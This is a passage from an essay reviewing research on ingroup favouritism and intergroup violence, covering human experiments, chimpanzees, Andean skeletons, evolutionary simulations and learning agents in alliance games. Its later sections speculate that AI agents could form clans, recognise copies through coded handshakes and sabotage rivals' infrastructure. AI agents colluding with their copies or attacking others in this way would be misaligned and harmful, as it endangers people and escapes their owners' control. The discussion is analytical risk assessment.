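The bias is widespread, but its strength varies. Sánchez-Zavala and colleagues cite a 2025 study that found it in all 20 countries tested, though much more strongly in some than in others. They also cite a review of four decades of experiments, in which reminding subjects of loyalty or competition increased the bias and emphasising equality reduced it. The same review found mixed evidence that people discriminate less when they hand out penalties, which Brewer had treated as fairly settled.

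The main rival explanation is that subjects expected favours in return. They couldn't give anything to themselves, which seemed to rule out self-interest, but each of them kept whatever the others gave them. Toshio Yamagishi, a social psychologist, argued that people treat a group as a system for exchanging favours, so subjects who expected insiders to look after each other would do the same. The strategy couldn't work in this experiment, because subjects' gifts didn't affect what they received. Karp, Jin and colleagues (1993) argued in *Raising the Minimum in the Minimal Group Paradigm* that the set-up misled subjects into acting as though it could. When they changed the experiment so that subjects' own rewards no longer depended on anyone else, the bias disappeared.

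*Ingroup favoritism in stag hunt game* (Imagawa and colleagues, 2026) describes another test of this reading, in which Jin and Yamagishi used the prisoner's dilemma. They told some subjects that they and their partner belonged to the same group and that the partner knew it too. They told others that they shared a group but that the partner didn't know. If people simply like insiders, both sets of subjects should have cooperated more than usual, but only the first set did. The second set cooperated about as often as people facing an outsider, presumably because a partner who didn't know about the shared group had no special reason to cooperate with them.

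Later evidence is more mixed. In *Cooperation and crossed categorization in a minimal group context*, Imada, Ito and colleagues (2024) gave subjects two arbitrary labels, so a partner could share both, one or neither. Subjects cooperated more with partners who shared both labels than with those who shared only one. This fits the view that people favour those they identify with. If shared labels only helped people predict who would return a favour, sharing one should have increased cooperation as much as sharing two. But subjects also expected more cooperation from people who shared their labels, and there was some evidence that this expectation explained part of the effect.

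I don't think this clearly favours either side, and the reciprocity reading is partly psychological. An agent with no instincts could use a label to guess who will return a favour. But Tajfel's subjects acted on that guess even where it couldn't help them, which looks more like a habit carried over from ordinary life than a calculation. They may have learned the habit or inherited it, but either way it falls short of violence. Imada and colleagues note that when people show favouritism in such games, they consistently give insiders extra help without giving outsiders less.

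### Separating altruism from parochialism

Some evolutionary theories of war, including a well-known computer model by Choi and Bowles, assume that people vary in two separate ways: in how much they will sacrifice for their own group and in how they weigh their group against others. Böhm, Glowacki and colleagues (2025), in *Untangling altruism and parochialism in human intergroup conflict*, tested this assumption in five studies with 1,121 participants. They describe a person's preferences as

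u = x + α·xᵢ + γ·xₒ,

where x is the person's own payoff, xᵢ is an insider's and xₒ is an outsider's. A person with a positive α is altruistic towards insiders. A person whose γ is smaller than α favours insiders over outsiders, but would pay to hurt an outsider only if γ were below zero. With γ at 0.2, for example, someone would give up 10 so that an outsider could gain 60, since 0.2 × 60 is 12. With γ at −0.2, the same person would give up 10 to make the outsider lose 60.

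Earlier studies measured favouritism by comparing how much people gave up for insiders and for outsiders. A completely selfish person gives nothing to either and so looks unbiased. Böhm and colleagues avoided this problem with two sets of six choices. In the first set, participants divided money between themselves and an unknown insider. In the second, they divided it between an insider and an outsider, with nothing at stake for themselves.

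Across all five studies, 43% of the measurements came from people who were generous and treated both groups alike. Another 29% came from selfish people who mildly favored their own group, 14% from generous people who mildly favored their own group, and 8% from selfish people who treated both groups alike. All other combinations, including every one with a strong bias against outsiders, made up the remaining 6% or so. In most of the samples, generous people tended to be less biased, but generosity and lack of bias were far from identical.

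Both traits helped to predict who would harm a rival group. The researchers recruited 193 fans of two fierce rivals in German football, Borussia Dortmund and Schalke 04, and put them in groups of three. Each fan could keep some money or pay it into a pool that rewarded their own group and took money from the other. Altruistic fans paid in more, and so did biased ones. In a further study, 425 American Democrats and Republicans could also pay into a second pool, which helped their own side without hurting the other. Altruistic people with little bias tended to use this pool, while altruistic people with more bias were readier to use the harmful one. The predictions were weak, though. Together with age and gender, the two traits explained about 12% of the variation in harmful payments among the fans and 4% among the partisans.

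The other two studies were about real conflict. The Nyangatom, a small-scale society in Ethiopia, often have deadly clashes with their neighbours. Böhm and colleagues compared 61 people living near the border with 50 living several days' walk away. Those near the border were more generous to other Nyangatom but no more biased against the enemy, and 100 of the 111 people fell into the mildly biased category. In the second study, 236 Americans each made choices about the two groups they thought were most in conflict and the two they thought were least in conflict, from a list that included Republicans and Democrats, Christians and Muslims, and meat-eaters and vegetarians. They were slightly more biased when choosing about the pair most in conflict, but no more or less generous.

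The same person can therefore be even-handed towards one group and biased against another, which Choi and Bowles's model doesn't allow. This counts against a general dislike of outsiders, but not against an instinct that responds to particular rivals. The studies also don't establish whether perceived conflict makes people biased or biased people see more conflict.

### Whether conflict makes people help their own side

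The greater generosity near the Nyangatom border is consistent with the idea that group members cooperate more when their group is under attack. Field experiments in Belfast are evidence against it. Silva and Mace (2014), in *Cooperation and conflict*, paid residents £5 for answering a survey and then invited 466 of them to give some of it away. Each person could give only to a cause the researchers had picked at random from three: the local Catholic primary school, the local Protestant one, and the charity Save the Children. The researchers also dropped 832 stamped letters on pavements, addressed to invented Catholic, Protestant and cancer charities, and counted how many were posted.

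About 76% of people gave when the school belonged to their own side, and 52% when it belonged to the other. The chance of giving to the other side's school was 64% among people who had felt least threatened by that side and 20% among those who had felt most threatened. The results for the letters were similar. But Silva and Mace found no evidence that threat made people help their own side more, and income and education explained more of the differences in generosity overall.

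In December 2012, Belfast City Council restricted the flying of the Union flag, and months of rioting followed. Silva and Mace (2015), in *Inter-Group Conflict and Cooperation*, repeated the donation experiment in two neighbourhoods during the riots and again a few months later. The average gift fell by about £1 during the riots. Gifts to schools on the donor's own side fell by £1.23, then partly recovered. This fall in own-side giving was only marginally significant, as the study had just 228 donation experiments spread over three kinds of recipient. The plausible range for the change runs from a fall of £2.58 to a rise of 11p, so a large increase in loyalty, at least as measured by donations, seems unlikely.

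Other studies had found more cooperation after violence. In Burundi, people who had suffered most in the conflict between Hutus and Tutsis gave more to anonymous neighbours. Silva and Mace object that the neighbours might have belonged to either group, so the gifts may have shown general kindness instead of loyalty. They also suggest that generosity might help a group in a war but gives it no particular advantage in a quarrel about flags, schools or housing. This could explain why the Nyangatom results differ, since a loyal companion is more useful to someone who expects a raid. If so, loyalty depends partly on how useful it is. This explanation is still a guess, because the two projects used very different measures.

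### The split among the Ngogo chimpanzees

A community of wild chimpanzees at Ngogo, in Uganda's Kibale National Park, split without anything like the different churches, schools and flags of Belfast's two sides. Sandel, He and colleagues (2026) traced the split through 30 years of observations in *Lethal conflict after group fission in wild chimpanzees*. The community was the largest known among wild chimpanzees, with about 200 members. For two decades they had associated mainly in two clusters, Western and Central, but they shared a territory, moved between clusters and sometimes mated across them.

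Scientific American's *Two hundred chimpanzees are embroiled in a ‘civil war’* dates the first open break to 24 June 2015. A party from the Western cluster heard chimpanzees from the Central cluster nearby, fell silent and ran, and the Central chimpanzees chased them. The clusters then began to avoid each other, and by 2018 they were separate groups with their own territories. UT Austin's *First Clearly Documented Split in World’s Largest Known Chimpanzee Community* puts the Western group at 83 chimpanzees and the Central group at 107.

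Over the next seven years, Western chimpanzees made 24 attacks on the Central group and killed at least seven mature males and 17 infants. Another 14 adolescent or adult Central males disappeared without having shown signs of illness, so the true number may be higher. The Western group did all the recorded killing, even though it was the smaller group. Chimpanzees travel in parties, and a party from the smaller group can still outnumber the chimpanzees it meets.

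These chimpanzees went from loose clusters to factions, then to avoidance and killing, without a religion, an ethnic identity or an ideology. Individuals that had once cooperated ended up on opposite sides, so kinship across the community and years of familiarity weren't enough to prevent violence. Aaron Sandel, who led the study, has suggested that cultural differences might be secondary in human conflicts too, though one community of chimpanzees can't establish that. Chimpanzees know one another individually, but people often have to judge strangers by signs such as an accent or a flag, which could help them organise much larger conflicts. Sandel has also cautioned against calling the split a civil war.

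The violence at Ngogo fits both the structural explanation and the psychological one. Its suspected causes are largely structural. The group had grown unusually large, its members competed for food and mates, and the order of dominance among males had changed. Several adult males who may have linked the two clusters had died the year before, and there was nobody to stop either side from attacking. But the participants were all chimpanzees, which Tooby and Cosmides named as one of the few species with a psychology for coalitional war. Chimpanzees usually treat neighbouring groups as enemies, so that psychology would also be expected to lead to raids once the community had become two groups with a border between them.

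The only earlier reported case raises the same difficulty. At Gombe in Tanzania in the 1970s, several chimpanzees broke away from a community that Jane Goodall was studying, after similar changes among its males, and their former companions later killed many of them. Some primatologists suspected that the bananas people gave the Gombe chimpanzees had caused this. Nobody fed the Ngogo chimpanzees, so feeding can't explain what happened there. But both cases involve chimpanzees, so neither shows whether animals with a different psychology would behave the same way.

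### Primate groups that live in peace

Relations between groups vary more among other primates. *Close encounters of the friendly kind* (Grueter and Pozzi, 2025) compiles reports of tolerant or friendly encounters between groups in 68 primate species. In 22 of these, encounters are usually peaceful. Bonobos, which are as closely related to humans as chimpanzees are, groom, play and share food with members of other groups, and sometimes form coalitions with them. Observers may also have missed many peaceful encounters, because a fight is easier to notice than two groups feeding quietly in the same tree.

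Grueter and Pozzi explain the differences largely by what animals stand to gain or lose. When food is too scattered to defend, groups have less reason to keep others out. An animal that meets another group can also find mates, learn where it might move, or gain protection from predators. Familiarity and kinship between groups then help peace last. Jackson and Nei similarly argue that countries hold back from attacking trading partners they profit from.

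Ancestry alone also does not easily explain which species are peaceful. The snub-nosed monkeys, possibly along with their relatives the doucs, are the only group of closely related species that are all largely peaceful. Other peaceful species have hostile relatives. Behaviour also varies within a species. Bonobos at Kokolopori and Wamba are friendlier to other groups than bonobos at LuiKotale and Lomako, and even among chimpanzees, females sometimes visit neighbouring communities peacefully.

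Differences in violence within a species are better evidence for structural causes than differences between species. Bonobos may be more peaceful than chimpanzees because they face different conditions, because they evolved different temperaments, or because different conditions led to different temperaments. Two populations of bonobos presumably inherit much the same psychology, so their circumstances, or perhaps learned habits, probably explain more of any difference between them.

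### Foragers and the ancient Andes

Humans lived by foraging for most of their history, so anthropologists have long argued about whether foragers made war. If war is very old, natural selection could have shaped human minds for it. If it appeared with farming and settled villages, changed circumstances are a more likely cause than an evolved tendency.

The argument persists partly because researchers mean different things by "war" (Basava 2025, *Social complexity is not strongly predictive of indiscriminate killing of wartime enemies*). Outside powers had also often pacified foraging peoples before anyone described them. Archaeology offers only a few early sites, such as Jebel Sahaba, where skeletons from roughly 13,000 to 18,000 years ago show repeated violence against adults and children. These sites may be typical or exceptional, and raids by small bands leave few traces. Surveys do show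 that mobile foragers sometimes fight wars, but their frequency and severity vary widely.

Even proof of ancient war wouldn't settle the matter. Ancient foragers had no courts or police either, so they faced mistrust and unenforceable promises as fully as anyone has since.

Basava used records of 73 societies to test whether larger and more centralised societies kill their enemies more indiscriminately, and found little or no evidence of a difference in either direction. Some small societies have had strict limits on whom fighters could kill. Among the Mae Enga of Papua New Guinea, fighters were supposed to spare women, children and the wounded, and clans exchanged goods and paid reparations that helped them make peace. Other small societies regularly killed men, women and young children.

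*Climate stability and low population pressure predict peaceful interactions over 10,000 years* (McCool, Wilson and colleagues, 2025) draws on a longer record, with data on the skeletons of 7,983 adults from 116 sites or clusters of sites in the Central Andes. About 21% had head or face injuries of the kind that violence usually causes. The researchers estimated the climate, population density and political organisation that each person lived with, then trained a model to predict who would have no such injuries.

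People were more likely to have escaped injury where population density was low. On the coast, the estimated probability fell from about 83% at low density to 70% at high density, and inland from about 80% to 67%, although early population growth inland seems to have coincided with less violence. People were also more peaceful when the climate was stable, even if it wasn't ideal for farming. McCool and colleagues argue that wetter conditions, though they should have improved crops, also made harvests less predictable, so people who had prepared for one kind of year suffered in another.

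This fits the bargaining model better than it fits a simple scarcity explanation. Hungry neighbours can still agree to divide what food there is. But an unpredictable climate could suddenly make one group weaker than another, and rapid shifts in power can prevent a deal. The study didn't test that mechanism, but it is one reason instability might matter more than poverty.

The structural explanation predicts less violence where somebody can enforce agreements, but political organisation made almost no difference to the level of violence in the Andes. McCool and colleagues call this finding tentative because they used only three categories: no state, a state, and the Inca empire. A state may also suppress feuds at home while waging war on its neighbours, and the two effects could cancel out.

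The study has other weaknesses. Researchers can't tell from a broken skull whether the blow came from a raider, a neighbour or a spouse, and the data exclude massacre sites and victims of sacrifice. Average rainfall and variation in rainfall were so closely correlated that the researchers had to drop variation from the model, so part of the argument about stability is an inference. The model also separated injured from uninjured people only moderately well.

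Still, people in the Andes probably had much the same inherited psychology throughout those 10,000 years, while the rate of injury changed with their circumstances. A psychology that stayed constant can't explain that change by itself, but it may be part of the explanation if evolved fears and rivalries become stronger when food is uncertain and neighbours are close.

### Groups as roles in a conflict

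The two explanations may be less separate than they look. In *Toward a computational theory of social groups*, Pietraszewski (2021) argues that psychologists have relied on intuition about what a group is instead of defining it. He proposes that when people think about a conflict, representing a group means assigning individuals to roles in a few three-party interactions.

Suppose A attacks B while C watches. C acts as A's ally by joining the attack, or as B's ally by retaliating against A. If B can't reach A and attacks C instead, B is treating A and C as members of the same group. An observer who can predict these moves knows who is in which group without knowing the individuals' labels or feelings.

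This definition covers both the Ngogo chimpanzees and football fans. It would also cover shipping firms in a port, if an attack on one reliably drew a response from another. It is less clear whether it covers Tajfel's teenagers, because the experiment gave them labels but nobody to attack or defend. They may have taken the labels as clues to who would take whose side. Pietraszewski criticizes theories built on economic games, which he considers far too simple to capture what people understand by a group.

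His account joins the two explanations because the roles come from the structure of the conflict, while keeping track of them takes particular mental abilities. Evolution may have supplied those abilities in humans, but his definition doesn't require them to have evolved, and he presents it as a standard for judging artificial as well as natural intelligence. The definition leaves out motive, so C would have the same role whether C defended B out of loyalty, for payment, or because C expected to be A's next target.

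### A psychology that is never absent

Researchers can change people's circumstances and observe how their behaviour changes, as Karp and colleagues did when they made subjects' rewards independent of one another. Historical changes in Belfast and the Andes allow similar but less controlled comparisons. Such comparisons can show that circumstances affect how primates with an evolved group psychology behave, but nobody can remove that psychology from a person or a chimpanzee to see how they would behave without it.

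Suppose people attack when their neighbours are weak and likely to grow stronger. They might have worked out that waiting is dangerous. Or they might feel a fear or an eagerness that natural selection favoured because it led their ancestors to attack at roughly the times when attacking was advantageous. Such an instinct would usually lead to the same attacks as calculation, so even perfect records of when people fight would fit both explanations. The two explanations would predict different behaviour in an agent that faced the same gains and dangers without having inherited the feelings, but no human society or primate group has ever included one.

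## Simulations of simple agents without human psychology

The agents in a simulation have no evolved feelings. They may consist of three or four settings and some rules for acting on them. If such agents end up favouring their own group or fighting outsiders, the cause must be in the rules rather than in human instinct, and the researcher can change the rules one at a time to find it.

### Favouritism on a grid

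*The Evolution of Ethnocentric Behavior* (Axelrod and Hammond, 2003) describes an early version of a simulation that became well known after they published it in 2006. Each agent occupies one site on a 50-by-50 grid and has up to four neighbours. It also has one of four colours, which serves as a tag, a visible mark that agents can use to sort one another into groups. Each agent has one rule for whether to help neighbours of its own colour and another for whether to help neighbours of other colours. It can therefore help everyone, help nobody, help only its own colour, or help only other colours.

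Each round has four steps:

1. A newcomer with a random colour and random rules appears on an empty site.
2. Every agent starts with a 12% chance of reproducing. Each neighbour it helps costs it 1 percentage point, and each neighbour that helps it adds 3.
3. Agents reproduce with the resulting probability if there is an empty site next to them. The offspring inherits its parent's colour and rules, with a 0.5% chance of a mutation in each.
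4. Each agent has a 10% chance of dying.

No rule in the simulation favours agents that help only their own colour. The agents have no memory, so they can't return favours, and a blue agent can receive help from other blue agents without helping any of them. Yet by the end of ten runs of 2,000 rounds each, 76% of agents helped only their own colour, compared with the 25% expected by chance. Agents helped neighbours of their own colour 90% of the time and refused to help neighbours of other colours 84% of the time.

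This follows from the numbers in step 2. Suppose a region of red agents that help only reds borders a region of blue egoists, which help nobody. A red agent on the border has three red neighbours, so its chance of reproducing is 12 − 3 + 9 = 18%. The blue agent facing it gets no help and stays at 12%. Both sides lose members at the same rate, so red offspring fill more of the gaps. The reds also beat blue agents that help everyone. A blue helper on the border helps the red agent and gets nothing back, so its chance is 12 − 4 + 9 = 17%, while the red agent's is 21%.

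Egoists do well at first by cheating. A blue egoist surrounded by blue helpers has a 24% chance of reproducing, so its offspring spread through the blue region. But soon most of their neighbours are egoists too, their chance of reproducing falls towards 12%, and nearby red helpers take over their sites. Axelrod and Hammond found that helpers of one colour suppressed egoists of another in this way.

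At least two thirds of agents still helped only their own colour when Axelrod and Hammond halved or doubled the number of colours, the mutation rate or the amount by which helping reduced an agent's chance of reproducing. The same was true when agents mistook a neighbour's colour 10% of the time. But when offspring appeared on random empty sites, egoists outcompeted the other types. With random placement, agents of the same colour meet the same mix of neighbours whatever their rules, so an egoist receives as much help as a helper does without giving any.

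A later critique, *The Geography of Ethnocentrism*, finds that even small changes in where offspring are placed greatly change the results. It argues that favouritism evolves only when neighbours are close relatives. It also finds that more cooperation evolves when the model has no groups, whereas Axelrod and Hammond had argued that favouritism can be necessary for cooperation when helping greatly lowers the helper's own chance of reproducing.

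The worst an agent on this grid can do is refuse to help. The model therefore explains favouritism but not hostility, which Axelrod and Hammond deliberately left out.

### Altruism and war

*The Coevolution of Parochial Altruism and War* (Choi and Bowles, 2007) models groups that can kill each other. The model is meant to represent human foragers of the late Ice Age and after. Agents separately inherit whether they make sacrifices for their own group and whether they are hostile or tolerant towards outsiders, which gives four types of agent.

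| | Pays towards a shared good | Gains from friendly outsiders | Fights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tolerant altruist | Yes | Yes | No |
| Hostile altruist | Yes | No | Yes |
| Hostile non-altruist | No | No | No |
| Tolerant non-altruist | No | Yes | No |

Within any group, tolerant non-altruists do best because they share in whatever the altruists provide, profit from friendly outsiders and never risk their lives. Without war, selection therefore removes both altruism and hostility to outsiders.

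War can reverse this. In each generation, groups meet in pairs, and the chance of a friendly meeting is the product of the two groups' shares of tolerant members. If the meeting is hostile, the chance of war equals the gap between the groups' shares of hostile altruists, since evenly matched groups avoid fighting. Suppose one group is 25% tolerant members and 70% hostile altruists, and the other is 60% tolerant members and 30% hostile altruists. The meeting is hostile with probability 1 − 0.25 × 0.60 = 0.85, and a hostile meeting leads to war with probability 0.70 − 0.30 = 0.40, so the overall chance of war is 34%. In the standard settings, 14% of the fighters on each side die. If the stronger side wins, the losing group also loses a share of its survivors equal to 2.5 times the gap, which in this example is all of them. The winners' offspring then take over the site.

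On average, a hostile altruist would leave more offspring if it switched to another type. The type survives because groups with many hostile altruists replace groups with few. Neither trait can spread without the other, because agents need hostility to start wars and altruism to fight in them.

Choi and Bowles simulated 20 groups of 26 agents, with a quarter of each generation moving to another group. The population spent most of its time in one of two states. In the first, nearly everyone was a hostile altruist and about 3.6% of the population died in war each generation, less than a third of one estimate for early humans. In the other, nearly everyone was a tolerant non-altruist and wars were rare. Either state could last a very long time until a run of chance events abruptly switched the population to the other. Larger groups and more movement between groups made hostile altruists rarer.

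Choi and Bowles built hostility into this model as a trait, so the model shows when selection would preserve it, not how it arises. In *Parochial Altruism*, Rusch, Böhm and Herrmann (2016) accept that the argument is logically consistent but call the evidence for its assumptions about ancestral conflict mixed.

The kind of resource at stake also matters. *The Evolution of Tribalism* (Seltzer, 2019) simulated East African herders who need pasture, which is spread widely, and water, which comes only from wells. Scarcity increased cooperation within tribes, even though the most altruistic fighters could be more likely to die. It also increased conflict between tribes, particularly when the scarce resource was concentrated in a few places that a united tribe could seize and hold. The fuel depot in the port is more like a well than like pasture. Seltzer built competition between whole tribes into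 the model, so it is better evidence about what strengthens tribalism than about whether tribalism would arise.

### Machines with a secret code

DeDeo and Miller simulated evolving machines that played the prisoner's dilemma repeatedly in pairs. The machines started without colours, which the grid agents had, or groups, which Choi and Bowles's agents had. DeDeo explains in Nautilus that he and Miller expected the winner to be tit-for-tat, a strategy that cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move.

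The machines that took over instead used their opening moves as a code. One might cooperate, cheat, cheat, cooperate, cheat and cooperate. If its opponent played the same sequence, the two eventually settled into permanent cooperation. If the opponent departed from the sequence, the machine cheated it for the rest of the game. Tit-for-tat fails in the second round, because it cooperates when the code requires cheating.

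Such a machine resembles CliqueBot, except that it recognises its copies by their behaviour instead of by reading their source code. Fighting also lowers its own score. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, it earns 1 a round against tit-for-tat, when it could earn 3 by cooperating. Selection can still favour these machines if they are common enough. Suppose they make up a share s of the population, the rest play tit-for-tat, and the games are long enough for the opening moves not to matter. These machines average 3s + (1 − s), or 1 + 2s, while tit-for-tat averages s + 3(1 − s), or 3 − 2s. They therefore do better than tit-for-tat only when they make up more than half the population. At 95%, they earn 2.9 a round and tit-for-tat earns 1.1.

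A code like this would have difficulty spreading in a population that already cooperates, but once most agents use it, almost no other strategy can spread. That may be why DeDeo and Miller's codes took over after periods of chaos. In the run that DeDeo shows, one machine became dominant around generation 300 and collapsed around generation 450, after copying errors had built up in the code and its users began fighting each other as they had fought outsiders. The population continued to alternate between long stretches of cooperation and general conflict.

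DeDeo's essay gives few technical details, but Knight, Harper and colleagues found similar codes in a much larger study, *Evolution Reinforces Cooperation with the Emergence of Self-Recognition Mechanisms* (2017). They tested every pairing of 164 strategies in populations of 2 to 14 players. In each round, all the players in a population played one another. The program then copied one player, with high scorers more likely to be chosen, and the copy replaced a player picked at random. This continued until only one strategy was left.

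Knight and colleagues also trained three new strategies to take over populations in which they started as half the players. Two of them evolved an opening code, or handshake, that nobody had programmed. The third, which trained with moves that went wrong 1% of the time, did not evolve one. This fits DeDeo's observation that errors destroy codes, but it is only one case, and that strategy had also trained in a smaller population.

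Strategies with handshakes were the best at keeping others out. Except in the smallest populations, the best at breaking in were mostly cooperative strategies that never cheated first but retaliated when cheated. Many of these had been trained to maximize their points, and they cooperated with many different opponents. In a population of 14, the most successful one took over from a single starting player about 21% of the time, compared with 7% for a strategy with no advantage. So the training goal seems to matter a good deal. Training to replace rivals produced closed clans in two cases out of three, while training to score well tended to produce agents that could work with strangers.

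Codes are also fragile when agents meet only once. In *Communication and cooperation* (Miller, Butts and Rode, 2002), 50 simple machines exchanged signals and then played a single prisoner's dilemma. A machine that gives the right signal and then defects gets a payoff of 5, and its victim cannot retaliate. The machines nearly always defected. Cooperation broke out about 3.5 times per thousand generations and lasted 4.5 generations on average.

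### Reputation and prejudice

Outsiders may also get worse treatment because a group has poor information about them. Nakamura and Masuda (2012), in *Groupwise information sharing promotes ingroup favoritism in indirect reciprocity*, studied agents that decide whether to help one another by reputation. Each group keeps its own ratings of everyone as good or bad, and its members help anyone their group rates as good. They apply exactly the same standard to insiders and outsiders. Nakamura and Masuda compared three ways of rating an agent:

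- Under image scoring, helping is good and refusing is bad.
- Under simple standing, refusing is acceptable if the other agent has a bad rating.
- Stern judging is like simple standing, but helping an agent with a bad rating is also bad.

If 1% of ratings are mistaken and half of all meetings are within a group, their formulas give these results:

| | Agents help insiders | Agents help outsiders |
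|---|---|---|
| Image scoring | 50% | 50% |
| Simple standing | 99% | 97% |
| Stern judging | 99% | 50% |

Stern judging produces a large bias because mistakes spread. Suppose group A mistakenly rates one member of group B as bad. The rest of B still rate that member as good and help it. A then rates those helpers as bad for helping a bad agent, and does the same to whoever helps them. Eventually A's ratings of outsiders are no better than chance. Mistakes about insiders don't spread, because the agents that help and the agents that judge them use the same ratings. Image scoring avoids the bias, but agents that help everyone can then spread, so a population using it doesn't last.

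This bias can arise without any dislike of outsiders and without selection. Nakamura and Masuda used selection only to check whether the bias would persist. In the port, the equivalent would be several firms that each keep a private blacklist. A shared log of who did what should remove most of the problem, since a population that shares one set of ratings can cooperate almost perfectly under either of the stricter rules.

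*Indirect Reciprocity and the Evolution of Prejudicial Groups* (Whitaker, Colombo and Rand, 2018) added prejudice as a number that agents can copy from one another. A prejudiced agent lowers its estimate of every outsider's reputation by some fraction. Suppose an agent with a reputation of 2 helps anyone whose reputation is at least as high. If it halves outsiders' reputations, it rates an outsider with a reputation of 3 at 1.5 and refuses to help. The agent's own group shares the prejudice and regards the refusal as justified, so the agent keeps its reputation within the group.

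The simulation began with 100 unprejudiced agents in five equal sub-populations. Agents periodically copied the settings of others, usually the more successful ones, with occasional random changes. These changes introduced prejudice, which became established within 10,000 generations. Prejudiced agents kept the resources they would have used to help outsiders who might never help them in return, and unprejudiced agents then became easier to exploit.

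Whitaker and colleagues found that prejudice fell when agents dealt mostly with outsiders, because they then needed a good reputation everywhere and prejudice put them at a disadvantage. Copying successful agents from the whole population, instead of only from one's own group, also reduced prejudice on average, though some runs still produced very prejudiced agents. A thoroughly prejudiced population recovered better if it contained more sub-populations, but only when about nine in ten interactions were with outsiders. With two sub-populations split 90 to 10, prejudice spread first in the smaller one, where a successful prejudiced agent was more likely to be copied, and then in the larger. Whitaker and colleagues suggest that populations of simple autonomous machines could develop prejudice in the same way, but prejudice in this model, as on the grid, means refusing to help.

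An agent can also judge others by type without belonging to a group. *The Rationality of Prejudices* (Chadefaux and Helbing, 2012) simulates a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which each player has five visible traits that partly determine how it behaves. A prejudiced player treats all players with the same traits as if they were one player. If it has met three players of some type and two of them cheated, it cooperates with the next one a third of the time. A tit-for-tat player learns about each player separately, so every cheat can exploit it once.

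Prejudiced players, who judged others by type, did better than players who used tit-for-tat or always cheated when players could expect to meet each other between two and six times. Constant cheating did best with fewer meetings, and tit-for-tat did best with more because it had time to learn about individuals. Prejudiced players did badly when traits were a poor guide to behaviour or when players often made random moves. They also did worse when more of the players were prejudiced, because prejudiced players keep changing their behaviour, which makes them hard to predict. The model has no copying or reproduction, so the advantage of prejudice comes entirely from learning faster.

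### Who decides whether a group fights

*The evolution of democratic peace in animal societies* (Hunt, Patel and colleagues, 2024) takes groups as given and models how their internal politics affects fighting between them. Two groups meet over a resource worth V, and each plays Hawk or Dove. Two Doves share the resource, and a Dove gives way to a Hawk. Two Hawks fight, and the loser suffers harm C, which is greater than V. If all members of a group share gains and losses equally, the stable outcome is that groups play Hawk with probability V/C. If other groups played Hawk more often than that, a group would do better by playing Dove, and if they played Hawk less often, it would do better by playing Hawk.

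Groups may fight more when their decisions are made by leaders who take more of the winnings and suffer less of the damage. In one of Hunt and colleagues' examples, the cost C is twice the prize V, and 30% of members are leaders. A leader gets about 22% more of the prize than a follower and bears about 18% less of the cost. With this modest inequality, their formulas imply that groups play Hawk 66% of the time if leaders decide and 44% of the time if followers do. Both groups play Hawk, and so fight, in about 44% of meetings under leaders, more than double the 20% under followers.

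Giving followers a small say changes nothing at first, because leaders respond by pushing harder for war. Followers get their way only when they are in the majority and have enough influence. If leaders suffer more than followers, sharing the decision makes groups more aggressive. Hunt and colleagues point to banded mongooses, whose groups fight often and violently. Females often lead their groups into these fights, where they gain chances to mate and are less likely than males to be killed.

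Part of Powell's point about ruling factions thus holds for simple agents that have no human institutions. In the port, the firms' owners might choose sabotage while dockworkers and customers suffered most of the damage. On this model, how the gains and losses were distributed would matter more than whether the agents were people or machines.

### What AI agents would share with these simulations

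The simulations refute the claim that group bias requires human psychology, but they only partly support the structural explanation. A machine that uses DeDeo and Miller's code attacks strangers because selection has given it a fixed disposition to do so, much like an instinct. It doesn't work out whether attacking would benefit it. Similar pressures might have produced the human instincts that Tooby and Cosmides describe. These models mostly show how circumstances can create a group psychology, so whether AI agents would acquire one depends on what selects them.

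Human-level AI agents would probably face selection too. Firms keep buying systems that perform well and drop those that don't, and developers build new models from successful old ones. But buyers can compare systems across the whole market, which is closer to the wide copying that reduced prejudice in Whitaker and colleagues' model than to copying within a group. The market may also reward profit without anyone else having to fail. When the number of contracts is fixed and each winner displaces a loser, selection is closer to the takeover contests in which handshakes evolved in Knight and colleagues' simulations.

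It is less clear whether AI agents would live among relatives, as the agents on the grid did. A firm that runs a thousand copies of one model creates something like a single-coloured region. In an open port, where agents deal with systems from every developer, conditions are closer to the version with scattered offspring, which favoured egoists over clans. There would then be fewer factions, but agents would not be kinder to each other. Agents could still use a developer's name as a tag, and would have reason to if systems from the same developer behaved alike. If owners gave copies of one model very different instructions, the name would be a poor predictor of behaviour, and agents would gain less from judging by it.

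Unlike these simple agents, human-level agents could also remember individuals, check records, make contracts and perhaps verify one another's intentions, as FairBot does, which would reduce their need to rely on a colour or a code. However, a code could last much longer among AI agents than among DeDeo and Miller's machines, whose codes failed because copying was imperfect, since copies of software are almost perfect. A developer's update might still make a code fail, as accumulated errors did, if the new version no longer recognised the old one.

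In these simulations, favouritism leads to violence only under further assumptions. Agents attack one another only in the models where researchers made attacks possible, and in several of the others the worst they can do is withhold help. AI agents that controlled cranes or fuel would be able to attack whether or not anyone meant them to have that ability.

The number of generations may matter most. In Whitaker and colleagues' model, prejudice took up to 10,000 generations to become established. Commercial AI systems have gone through far fewer, so market selection looks too slow to produce clans any time soon. Training is much faster. Knight and colleagues' strategies evolved their handshakes in fewer than 50 generations, so agents trained by competing to replace one another could already have such habits when they arrive in the port.

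## AI agents in games of alliance, betrayal and scarcity

Most agents in those simulations followed a few fixed rules, and the population changed mainly because some agents replaced others. Systems able to run a port would learn from experience or reason in words. Researchers have put agents that learn and agents that reason in words into games where allies are valuable or a resource is scarce, without first assigning them to groups. If these agents form factions or fight, a group label can't be the cause.

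### Learning to form an alliance

Learning agents can struggle to discover alliances that would benefit them. *Learning to Resolve Alliance Dilemmas in Many-Player Zero-Sum Games* (Hughes, Leibo and colleagues, 2020) studies this using reinforcement learning, in which an agent tries actions and comes to repeat those that bring reward. The players' payoffs in these games always add up to the same total, so allies can gain only at someone else's expense.

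In one of these games, Matching, three players each choose 0 or 1. If all three choose alike, each gets 1/3. Otherwise, the player whose choice differs from the other two gets nothing, and the others get 1/2 each. Suppose C stubbornly chooses 0 every time. A and B then face the following game, with A's payoff first:

| | B chooses 1 | B chooses 0 |
|---|---|---|
| **A chooses 1** | 1/2, 1/2 | 0, 1/2 |
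| **A chooses 0** | 1/2, 0 | 1/3, 1/3 |

A and B do best if they both choose 1, which leaves C with nothing. But if A chooses 1 and B doesn't, A gets nothing. Choosing 0 is never worse for A, and it is better if B chooses 0, so any doubt about B gives A a reason to side with C. The agents learned to choose 0 and got 1/3 each, unless they began with the alliance in place.

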